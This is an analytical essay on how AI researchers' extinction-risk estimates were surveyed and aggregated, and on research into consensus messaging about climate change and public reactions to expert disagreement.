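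Critics quoted by Scientific American suspected a bias of this kind. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and guessed that those who accepted would be more junior or keen to be heard. She was partly right, because when Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to respond. However, seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. Women were also less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond too, and they gave higher estimates of the danger, so their lower response rate would have made the results slightly too low.

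Another critic, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. In all, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have given less than 10% on the plain question, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 47% to about 40%. This rough check leaves out people who guessed the subject and never opened the survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but it named some of the researchers and linked to earlier surveys.

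The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace reports that their median was also 5%, and few of them can have taken part because they were campaigning about extinction. Worried researchers are therefore very unlikely to have produced the 5% median by volunteering in large numbers.

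But this reply strengthens another criticism, Dietterich's doubt that most people answering such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. If respondents who had barely considered the subject had the same median as everyone else, the 5% figure partly reflects first reactions. It shows that ordinary AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

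### Framing and funding

Dietterich also complained that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Of the four extinction questions, only the general one included this assumption. The other three produced higher shares, so the assumption can't be what made the results alarming.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for probabilities reveals little about their diversity or uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of framing the risk. But the results published by AI Impacts show a good deal of diversity and uncertainty. For example, 64% of respondents gave some chance to an extremely good outcome and some chance to an extremely bad one. AI Impacts also asked about eleven worrying scenarios, most of them unrelated to extinction. The criticism is fairer when applied to news reports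 that give only the extinction figure.

A more serious worry is that the format of a question affects the probabilities people give, as it clearly does with AI researchers. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take for that chance to reach a given level. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

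A study by the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

Grace replies that a researcher who believed the chance was tiny would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the suggestion that people were rounding up, but it doesn't show what they would have said after thinking about lightning. Grace also notes that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, although people who were already worried may have thought about it more. Giving the two formats to random halves of a large group of AI researchers would settle whether the format changes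 their answers.

Some critics distrust the survey because of who paid for it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund financed it, and AI Impacts has received money from several organisations that promote *effective altruism*, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so there is little need to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. She is probably right that nobody adjusted the questions to suit a funder. But funders also influence what the public hears by deciding which surveys take place, and defending a survey's methods does not address that influence.

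The critics have views of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues favour the idea that AI is a "normal" technology, and they read their 3% as support for it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that speculation about extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Asking the same people both the open and the closed questions would be more useful than further argument about anyone's motives, because it would show how many researchers who give extinction a 10% chance also name it as their main worry.

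### How old the answers are

The AI Impacts answers are more than three years old, and the UCL answers date from June and July 2024. Opinion in this field can change quickly. AI Impacts respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 when surveyed in the summer of 2022, and by 2047 when surveyed in October 2023.

Earlier surveys don't support assuming that researchers have become more worried since then. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though respondents expected powerful AI sooner in 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite another team's 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, which found a median of 2%.

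The public debate has also changed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Researchers answering today would have heard far more about extinction than those who answered in 2023. It is hard to know whether that would raise their estimates or provoke a backlash.

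AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. Even those answers would now be about two years old. For now, anyone who quotes the 2023 survey should give the year and use the past tense, as in "in 2023, AI researchers gave".

### Turning many answers into one number

Suppose five experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%. The *mean* is the sum divided by five:

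(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 66.1 / 5 = 13.2%.

A third method uses odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, because there is one chance in ten that the event happens and nine in ten that it doesn't. The five answers become odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. To get the *geometric mean of odds*, multiply the five together and take the fifth root:

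999 × 99 × 19 × 9 × 1 = 16,912,071, and the fifth root of that is about 27.9.

The pooled odds are therefore 1 to 27.9, a probability of 1/28.9, or about 3.5%. A writer could honestly report the same five opinions as 3.5%, 5% or 13.2%.

The methods differ because they react differently to extreme answers. The table shows what happens when one expert changes their mind.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
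|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This limits the influence of people who exaggerate or misunderstand the question, but also that of an expert with an extreme view and excellent reasons for it. The median describes a typical respondent's view well, which is usually what reporters want to convey.

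The mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right. Someone who picked one of the five at random and believed that expert's answer would put the chance of extinction at 13.2% on average. The mean is useful for deciding how much to spend on precautions because it accounts for the chance that the most worried expert is right. However, 10 of the 13.2 percentage points come from the expert who said 50%, so trusting the mean requires trusting the highest answers.

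The geometric mean of odds assumes that the experts are all estimating the same thing, with errors that are as likely to multiply the true odds as to divide them by the same factor. A drop from 1% to 0.1% therefore counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 10%. An advantage of the method is that if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds also double, which is not true of the mean. Its weakness is that tiny probabilities strongly affect the result. In the table, a single expert who moves from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the result by almost three quarters. An expert who says exactly 0% makes the result zero, whatever the others say.

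This problem arises in the AI Impacts survey, in which some people answered 0%. To pool the odds, an analyst would first have to replace each zero with a small number, and that choice could largely determine the result. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but nobody knows which fractions. The median does not have this problem, because it stays the same whether those answers mean 0% or one in a million.

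No average can show how much the experts disagree, so any average needs to come with the spread of the answers. The median of the five estimates would be the same if all five experts had said 5%, even though the highest estimate is actually 500 times the lowest. In a large survey, the lowest and highest answers are a poor guide to the spread because one eccentric respondent can set either of them. It is usually better to say how many people fell into each part of the range. On the general question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 42% of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more.

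## How consensus messages work on climate change

A single figure, the share of scientists who agree, summarises expert opinion on human-caused climate change well. Psychologists have spent more than a decade testing how people respond to it. Most people sharply raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. Their own beliefs change much less, and their support for action barely changes, if at all.

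### From the message to support for action

The gateway belief model breaks the effect of a consensus message into steps. Suppose an American thinks that 67% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change (about the average guess), then reads that 97% do. Her estimate of the consensus rises. Because she takes agreement among experts as a sign that they are right, she becomes a little surer that the climate is changing and that people are the cause. Her higher estimate and these beliefs make her more worried, and her beliefs and worry make her more willing to support action. The message doesn't mention policy, so the model predicts that it will change her support less than her estimate of the consensus.

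Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Participants answered the same questions, on scales from 0 to 100, at the start and end of an online survey. In between, most saw one of eleven versions of the 97% message, such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group saw none. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points.

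The researchers then estimated how much each later answer changed for every one-point change in the answers before it. Multiplying their estimates through gives the effect at each step:

- Belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.5 points
- Belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points
- Worry: (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.5 × 0.07) + (1.9 × 0.13) = about 1.25 points
- Support for action: (1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) = about 0.5 points

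So a 12.8-point gain in perceived consensus raised support by about half a point. Average support across the whole sample rose by 1.7 points, but that figure includes the control group, so it doesn't isolate the message's effect.

Three of the four researchers repeated the experiment on 6,301 Americans, half of whom saw the message (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019, *The Gateway Belief Model*). To hide its purpose, they also asked about drunk-driving laws, the Apple Watch and a Star Wars film, and told participants that a computer had picked the 97% statement at random from a large database. Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 percentage points among people who saw the message and by 0.6 among those who did not, though some of that gain may just be people repeating a number they had recently read. Support for action, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.11 points with the message and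 0.03 without it.

### How well the result holds up

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Consensus messages had very similar effects for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few vaccine experiments to draw a conclusion.

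Most earlier climate experiments had taken place in the United States. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people on six continents, mainly through social media and mailing lists. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day, so every participant saw the number 97, but only some saw it applied to climate scientists.

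| Effect of the 97% message on | Van der Linden and colleagues, 2019 (d) | Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (g) | Većkalov and colleagues (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.12 (belief in the scientific claim, all topics) | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | As above | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | – | 0.05 |
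| Support for action | 0.09 | – | 0.02 |

All three studies found a medium or large effect on perceived consensus and a small effect on belief. The effect on support was about a tenth of the effect on perceived consensus in the American experiment, and too small to distinguish from zero in the 27-country study.

The disagreement about support is smaller than it looks. Participants in the 27-country study already put the consensus at about 85% on average, so the message had less to correct. If the effect on support had shrunk in proportion to the effect on perceived consensus, it would have been about 0.05, which is within the study's margin of error (−0.03 to 0.08). The American researchers also measured each person's support both before and after the message, which makes small changes easier to detect. One exposure probably has a very small effect on support, at least where many people underestimate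 the consensus.

Van der Linden and colleagues argue that even small effects matter across a whole population, because votes such as the Brexit referendum (51.9% to 48.1%) have been decided by small margins. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.09 standard deviations would raise public support for a measure from 50% to about 53.6%. That would be a good result for a one-sentence message, but it also assumes that everyone reads the message, that the effect lasts until the vote, and that a general wish for more action becomes support for a particular measure.

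### Adding that climate change is a crisis

A third group in the 27-country study read the 97% message followed by "88% of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis". This second message is closer to what people want to know about AI extinction risk, because it reports how serious scientists think a problem is, and the agreement is high but not near-unanimous.

The second sentence had little effect beyond raising people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis (d = 0.23 compared with the control group) and their confidence in those estimates. People who read both sentences were no more worried (a difference of −0.01), supportive of action (0.00) or convinced that there is a crisis (−0.02) than people who read only the first.

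One likely reason is that there was little misperception to correct. Before seeing any message, participants underestimated the share of scientists who see a crisis by only about four points on average, and the German sample slightly overestimated it. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not sound high enough to persuade, since even a little visible dissent can weaken a message. The experiment can't separate these explanations; to do so, researchers would need to test an 88% message on people who believed the figure was much lower.

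The sentence also misdescribed the experts surveyed. The 88% came from a survey of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change authors, who write for the United Nations body that assesses climate research, not from a survey of climate scientists in general.

### Does perceived consensus cause the other changes?

Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people interpret science, has made the best-known case against the gateway belief model. Landrum and Slater review that dispute and add their own criticisms in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*.

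The 2015 paper traced an indirect effect of the message on support, through perceived consensus, belief and worry, but didn't show that people who saw the message ended up more supportive overall than people who didn't. Under an older statistical rule, researchers shouldn't look for such a chain unless they have first found an overall effect. Many statisticians now reject the rule because opposite effects can cancel out. For example, if a message raised support by five points among Democrats and lowered it by five among an equal number of Republicans, the average change would be zero even though the message had affected both groups. That objection to the rule is sound, but it is a poor defence of the 2015 paper's model because both parties moved in the same direction in these experiments.

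The 2019 replication is a better defence because it found an overall difference in support between randomly assigned groups. Landrum and Slater reply that the same paper reports no significant direct paths from the message to belief, worry or support. But a direct path is the part of the effect that remains when perceived consensus is held constant. If the message works entirely by changing perceived consensus, nothing should remain, so the model predicts this result.

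A more serious problem is that the researchers randomly assigned only the message, not changes in perceived consensus, belief or worry. Someone who is easily persuaded might raise all of these answers together, and the correlations would look the same even if perceived consensus had no influence on the rest. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that showing how belief and worry affect support would take separate experiments. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a set of studies on support for vaccination, messages raised perceived consensus by about ten points. People who perceived more consensus were also more supportive of vaccination, but the researchers found no evidence that raising perceived consensus increased support.

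Kahan also objects to how the 2015 experiment measured support. Participants said whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, and someone could answer "much more" and still vote against a carbon tax. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that the measure is broad, and the 27-country study used nearly the same question. The evidence that consensus messages increase support for specific climate policies is therefore even weaker than it appears from the table.

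### Why years of campaigning have not settled the matter

Kahan's simplest argument is that campaigners have publicised the consensus for years, yet Americans are still divided over climate change. If the message worked, he argues, the division should have shrunk.

One reply is that most people had not absorbed the message. In 2014, only 12% of Americans put scientific agreement at 90% or more. Van der Linden and colleagues add that perceived consensus has risen since 2010, while polarisation over whether humans cause climate change has fallen. That trend fits their theory, but many other things changed in that time. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes the best field evidence, a large Czech study in which telling people about a consensus of trust in the COVID-19 vaccine increased vaccination. So a consensus message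 can change behaviour outside a survey, at least when the behaviour is a single, specific act.

Another reply is that people also hear the opposite message. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two American experiments that used the Oregon petition, which claims that 31,487 American scientists reject man-made climate change. Like a consensus message, the petition cites a large number of scientists, but as proof that experts disagree.

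In the larger experiment, with 755 people, perceived consensus was 63.1% among those who saw the petition and 72.4% among those who did not. Those who saw it also had slightly lower belief and worry, and their support for action was 0.20 points lower on the seven-point scale. That is more than twice the 0.08 points that the true message added in the 2019 experiment, although the samples were very different. In the smaller experiment, all 207 people had seen the 97% message a week earlier. Perceived consensus was 82.7% among those who then saw the petition and 89.6% among the rest, but the differences in worry and support could have been due to chance.

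These results are good evidence that misinformation lowers perceived consensus, but weaker evidence that lower perceived consensus then reduces belief and worry, which in turn reduce support. In the larger experiment, changes in perceived consensus were correlated with changes in support but not with changes in belief or worry. The petition also denies outright that humans are changing the climate, so it may have affected some people's beliefs without first changing how much they thought scientists agree.

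*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports that misinformation largely cancels the effect of a consensus message when people see both, but that warning people about the misinformation in advance preserves up to two-thirds of the effect. This weakens Kahan's argument against the psychological claim that consensus messages work, though his argument is still a good reason not to expect much from a campaign that opponents will answer.

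### What people conclude about the scientists

People can also draw conclusions about the experts themselves from how much they agree. If climate scientists were guessing, they would split roughly evenly. When 97% of them agree, guessing is no longer plausible, and the two main remaining explanations are that they are good at finding the truth or that something is biasing them all in the same direction. The consensus message should persuade people who believe the first explanation but not those who believe the second.

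In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated how likely human-caused climate change was, how skilled the scientists on each side were, and how likely those scientists were to take a position regardless of the evidence. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about 0.24 points. Higher agreement also led them to see the scientists in the majority as more skilled and, to a smaller degree, more biased.

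Orchinik and colleagues conclude that the scientists' perceived credibility, especially their perceived skill, explains up to about 40% of the effect of consensus on belief. The share was 45% in this group and 40% in a second sample of 521 people, but only 9% in a third sample of 1,446. Of the two additional experiments, they preregistered only the last. They suggest that differences between the participants may explain the variation. It seems safe to say that some people judge the scientists as well as the climate when they hear about a consensus, but it is unclear how much of the effect this usually explains.

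People's reactions varied widely. About a quarter believed in climate change less at 99% agreement than at 50%. When the figure rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. Some of that must be imprecision, because people who mean to repeat an answer on a 100-point scale will often give a slightly lower one the second time. But people who lowered their belief also tended to lower their rating of the majority's skill, which suggests that some of them found near-unanimity suspicious. Changes in how people rated the scientists explained the differences in people's reactions better than party, age, education or general trust in university scientists did.

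### Political identity and reactance

Kahan and others have also argued that political identity prevents consensus messages from persuading people. On this view, people judge evidence by whether it suits their group, so telling conservatives about the climate consensus should either leave their views unchanged or move them further from it.

In the large experiments, consensus messages mostly worked on conservatives too. In the 2019 replication, conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, partly because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76%. Their own beliefs changed about as much as other people's. In the 27-country study, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists also raised their estimates more on average, because they started lower. Among people who started from the same estimate, though, those on the left tended to raise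 theirs more. Being on the right therefore seems to reduce the effect of the message without eliminating it. However, Orchinik and colleagues cite a study across 63 countries in which consensus messages worked on liberals but not on other groups.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that conservatives accept the figure because doing so doesn't threaten their identity. A person can admit that scientists agree without agreeing with them. This is plausible, and it also helps explain why the effect shrinks so much between accepting the figure and changing one's own opinion.

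*Reactance* is the resentment people feel when they think someone is trying to push them into a view. Landrum and Slater point out that "97% of scientists agree" carries an unstated instruction to believe what the scientists believe. They cite a 2019 experiment by Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski that found reactance among Republicans and climate sceptics. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach published a reply denying that consensus messages cause reactance, but Landrum and Slater note that Republicans and sceptics in the reply's data were more likely to find the message manipulative.

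Both sides may be right, because people can resent a message without moving away from it. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that the messages backfire overall. Some individual studies do find backfires. Landrum and Slater describe one in which Americans who strongly supported unregulated markets attributed less of climate change to humans, and trusted scientists less, after seeing a consensus message. Resentful people might also be missing from the results because they quit, but there is little sign of this in the 27-country study. Right after the message, 267 people quit the group that saw the 97% sentence and 296 quit the group that saw both sentences, compared with 368 in the group that read about dentists.

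Some conservatives will therefore probably dislike the message, but it is unlikely to make conservatives as a group more sceptical. Resentment could still do harm that these experiments rarely measure, such as making people less willing to listen next time.

### Counting scientists or describing the evidence

Landrum and Slater's other main objection is that a percentage represents science poorly. John Cook, who founded Skeptical Science and promotes consensus messages himself, once expressed this objection by saying that climate science rests on "empirical measurements, not a show of hands". A percentage also draws attention to the dissenters. People who hear "97%" may wonder what the other 3% know, and opponents of climate action have long portrayed such dissenters as modern Galileos.

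Landrum and Slater prefer messages that describe how scientists reached their conclusion. One example explains that a panel of 20 scientists reviewed hundreds of studies of genetically modified food, took evidence in public and had other experts check the report. Such a message gives the audience reasons to trust the conclusion, but it takes several paragraphs.

Numbers have an advantage over verbal descriptions of the consensus. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) compared numerical messages with a statement that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agree. People who saw the numerical messages gave higher estimates of the consensus, while the verbal statement did no better than no message. Landrum and Slater reply that the test favours numbers, because it asks people for a percentage after showing some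 of them the right one. Their objection is fair, but vague wording is also a problem. When Landrum and colleagues asked people what share of scientists must agree before there is a consensus, the average answer was 62%. Many people who read only that "there is a scientific consensus" will therefore imagine far more disagreement than exists.

Explaining what a scientific consensus is may help on some topics. Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change* reports an experiment in which van Stekelenburg and colleagues gave people this explanation before telling them what most scientists think. This corrected mistaken beliefs about genetically modified food but was less effective on climate change.

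A message can also give both the consensus figure and a reason to trust it. Orchinik and colleagues showed some participants a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science before asking about the different levels of agreement. This paragraph raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, in addition to the effect of the consensus figure. A paragraph about the safeguards that limit bias in climate science had a less certain effect on belief, and neither paragraph much changed how biased people thought the scientists were.

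## How audiences respond when experts are seen to disagree

When people learn that experts disagree, they tend to become a little less sure of the disputed claim, while their trust in the experts changes less. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read one short article about climate, vaccines, food or health, so it is a better guide to first reactions than to the effect of hearing about the same dispute for years.

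### How much dissent it takes

Belief might fall in proportion to dissent. For climate change, Orchinik and colleagues measured a change of about 0.24 points of belief for each percentage point of agreement. At that rate, a fall in agreement from 97% to 80% would lower belief by about 4 points, and a fall from 97% to 50% would lower it by about 11. Alternatively, the first visible dissent might cause most of the drop in belief.

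In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) told some Americans what share of experts agreed (98%, 80% or 60%, for example) and told others nothing about the scientific debate. Even modest dissent reduced support for environmental policy, which was significantly lower at 80% agreement than at 98%, as Logemann and colleagues note. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes near-unanimity by default, but this fits poorly with climate surveys, in which the average American guessed that about 67% of scientists agreed. A simpler explanation is that many people don't think about dissent until someone mentions it.

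The average also hides opposite reactions, according to Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. Higher agreement increased support only among people who already trusted scientists. Among people with little trust it reduced support, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. (The size of the study is unclear. Aklin and Urpelainen report 1,000 participants, while Gustafson and Rice list 3,331 in two experiments.)

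Johnson (2018), in *"Counting votes" in public responses to scientific disputes*, tested much finer gradations of disagreement and found no sharp change in responses. About 2,600 Americans read a mock article about two groups of scientists who disagreed. Johnson used 13 splits, from 100–0 through 50–50 to 0–100, and eight topics, including dietary salt and dark matter. The split had some effect on how much agreement readers saw, but less on their attitudes to the topic or to science. Johnson also found no large difference between full consensus and near-consensus.

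Both results could be right, since people may want more certainty before backing a policy than before forming an opinion about dark matter. But the evidence for a sudden drop comes largely from one experiment, so a gradual decline is the safer assumption.

The evidence also roughly warrants a gradual decline. Suppose a large group of experts provides only as much evidence as five independent ones, each of whom is right 60% of the time, and a reader starts at even odds. A 98–2 split is then equivalent to 4.9 votes against 0.1, which gives odds of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to the power 4.8, about 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%. An 80–20 split gives 77%, and a 60–40 split gives 60%. A reader would therefore be overreacting to abandon a claim because a fifth of the experts reject it, and underreacting to treat a 60–40 split as nearly settled.

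### Why people think experts disagree

The effect of a dispute also depends on what people think caused it. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*. They asked 342 Americans to rate seven forecasts each from a set of 56, such as the unemployment rate in six months and whether Miami will be under water within 50 years. Participants rated how much they thought experts disagreed, how complex and random the subject was, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and willing to admit uncertainty the experts were.

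The researchers looked at which ratings were associated with perceived disagreement across the 56 forecasts, and found that this depended on who gave the ratings. They did not ask why experts disagree.

| Participants | They saw more disagreement where they also saw | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores on reasoning tests | Less competent experts | 11% |
| Higher scores on reasoning tests | More complexity, randomness and bias | 46% |
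| Little self-reported knowledge of the field | Less competent experts | 20% |
| Some or a lot of self-reported knowledge | More biased experts | 25% |

Only people who did well on the reasoning tests, who also tended to have more education, attributed expert disagreement to the world being hard to understand and unpredictable. They also attributed it to bias. Self-reported knowledge of a field was unrelated to test scores and was associated only with suspecting bias. If the pattern holds for AI, people who follow the subject closely may be especially likely to blame the dispute on money or ideology.

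These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Someone who already thinks economists are incompetent may assume that they disagree a lot. Studies that ask people directly why experts disagree also get different answers. In an earlier American survey described by Dieckmann and colleagues, 55% of people blamed incompetence, self-interest and lack of knowledge together for disputes over industrial risks. In a Finnish study of food additives, less educated people mostly cited the difficulty of obtaining knowledge, while the more educated cited self-interest. It is therefore unclear which groups favour which explanation, but some people in every study suspected self-interest or bias.

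People also draw fewer distinctions than experts do between reasons for disagreement. *Lay Americans' views of why scientists disagree with each other* (2018) reports an experiment in which 453 people considered five explanations: the complexity of the problem, self-interest, values, competence, and choices of theory or method. They did not distinguish self-interest from values, or competence from choice of method. A scientist who says "we use different methods" may mean this as an innocent explanation, but listeners may take it to mean that some of the scientists are incompetent.

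### Disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty

A scientist can express uncertainty without mentioning disagreement, for instance by giving a range. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants, and sorted them by the type of uncertainty participants read about. They counted an effect as harmful if it reduced belief in the message, the credibility of its source, willingness to follow its advice, or certainty, including participants' estimates of how certain scientists are.

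| What people read about | Example | Publications finding a benefit | Publications finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among experts or in the evidence | Scientists dispute a vaccine's safety | 0 | 17 |
| A numerical range or probability | "7–15 cm" or "a 65% chance" | 7 | 0 |
| A known gap in knowledge | "Much remains unknown" | 6 | 7 |
| The possibility that science will change | "The best available at present" | 2 | 1 |

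The contrast between the top two rows overstates the damage that disagreement does. In five of the 17 publications, readers only lowered their estimate of how certain scientists were, which is a correct conclusion to draw from an article about scientists disagreeing. Belief in the claim, or attitudes towards it, fell in seven, and the credibility of the source fell in four. Altogether, 29 publications tested disagreement.

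In one experiment on electromagnetic fields, readers who learned of a disagreement rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly. In a set of experiments on chemical hazards, a numerical range made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert.

A newer analysis casts more doubt on the contrast between disagreement and numerical uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, averaged the results of 43 papers instead of counting the significant ones. Disagreement made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, and numerical uncertainty by 0.15. If half of an audience accepted a claim, effects of that size would reduce the share to about 45% and 44% respectively. Averaging is better than counting at detecting small effects, which small experiments like many of those Gustafson and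 Rice reviewed can easily miss. Disagreement therefore probably does a little damage, but it has not been shown to do more than a numerical range.

A statement about AI extinction risk such as "Researchers' estimates run from 0% to 70%" gives a numerical range, but the range exists because the researchers disagree. Readers might take it as a careful measurement or as a quarrel.

Disagreement can also raise or lower alarm, depending on the claim. Readers tend to worry more about a vaccine when scientists disagree about whether it is safe, but support for climate action can fall when scientists disagree about whether the climate is in danger. In both cases people become less convinced of the main claim. A report that leads with "AI could cause extinction, though some experts disagree" may therefore reduce worry, while one that leads with "AI is under control, though some experts disagree" may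 increase it. The effect depends on readers' prior opinions too. In an experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed.

### Trust in the experts and in science

Belief in a claim and trust in the people who make it can change separately. Guo and colleagues found that disagreement reduced favourable attitudes but had no significant effect on credibility, and that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly improved credibility (d = 0.09). *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies of uncertainty in general and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of those studies had found no effect in either direction.

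This is reassuring for a scientist who wants to be candid, but most of the studies used fictional communicators. Readers have no history with a fictional professor, so they have no reason to feel let down. A real health agency or AI company has a reputation to lose, and some people already distrust it.

An average effect near zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. In the chemical-hazard experiments, for example, the same range made a source look both more honest and less competent. Which effect matters more depends on the audience's main doubt. An admission of uncertainty may reassure people who suspect AI researchers of exaggerating for money, but it may seem to confirm the view of people who doubt that anyone understands the subject.

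A single article does less to change trust in science as a whole. In Johnson's experiment, even large changes in how experts were split had little effect on views of science. Surveys of people's wider experience are more worrying. Scimex's *Conflicting health advice drives confusion, but doctors are still the most trusted* describes a survey that asked 5,842 American adults how often health recommendations seem to change or conflict. Those who perceived more uncertainty trusted health agencies less. In *The French trust more the sciences they perceive as precise and consensual*, Pfänder and Mercier (2025) found a similar pattern across scientific disciplines.

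The surveys and experiments may differ because years of contradictory advice do harm that one article cannot. But people who distrust health agencies probably also notice and remember more contradictions. Both explanations are likely partly right, but a survey taken at one time can't separate them.

It also matters who the critic is. PsyPost's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust* describes experiments by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner on how Americans reacted to models of the pandemic. Criticism of the models lowered trust in science when it came from Democrats but not when it came from Republicans. Perhaps people expected Republicans to criticise the models and learned little when they did. Similarly, a warning from a known campaigner against AI might change fewer minds than the same warning from someone with a reputation for optimism.

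### When experts hide their disagreement

Hiding a dispute avoids the small loss of belief, at least for a while. Kreps and Kriner found that messages that acknowledged uncertainty about the COVID-19 models persuaded fewer people than those that presented disaster as certain. But trust in science was lower when scientists reversed their predictions. Kriner concluded that playing down uncertainty can win support in the short term but do harm later, when new data contradict the old advice.

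In a British online experiment, people read an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that sounded either certain or uncertain, and then read information that conflicted with it. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust and became less willing to be vaccinated. In a North American experiment with 1,399 people, reminders that official health guidance had changed made people think less of the authorities. A brief warning beforehand that guidance might change eliminated the effect.

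The authorities in both experiments were overconfident or changed their minds, but none concealed a disagreement. People may find a cover-up harder to forgive. A closer test would be to tell people that an expert panel was unanimous and later show them minutes that recorded a split vote. The loss of trust would probably be at least as large as in these experiments, but that is a guess.

Some disagreements become public however careful the experts are. In 2021 the British government's vaccine advisory committee judged the benefit to healthy 12- to 15-year-olds too small to justify vaccinating all of them against COVID-19. The government authorised the vaccinations a few days later. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik discuss this case in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust* and argue that experts can earn trust by admitting that they are uncertain and often disagree. The experiments on overconfidence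 give more support to admitting uncertainty than to admitting frequent disagreement.

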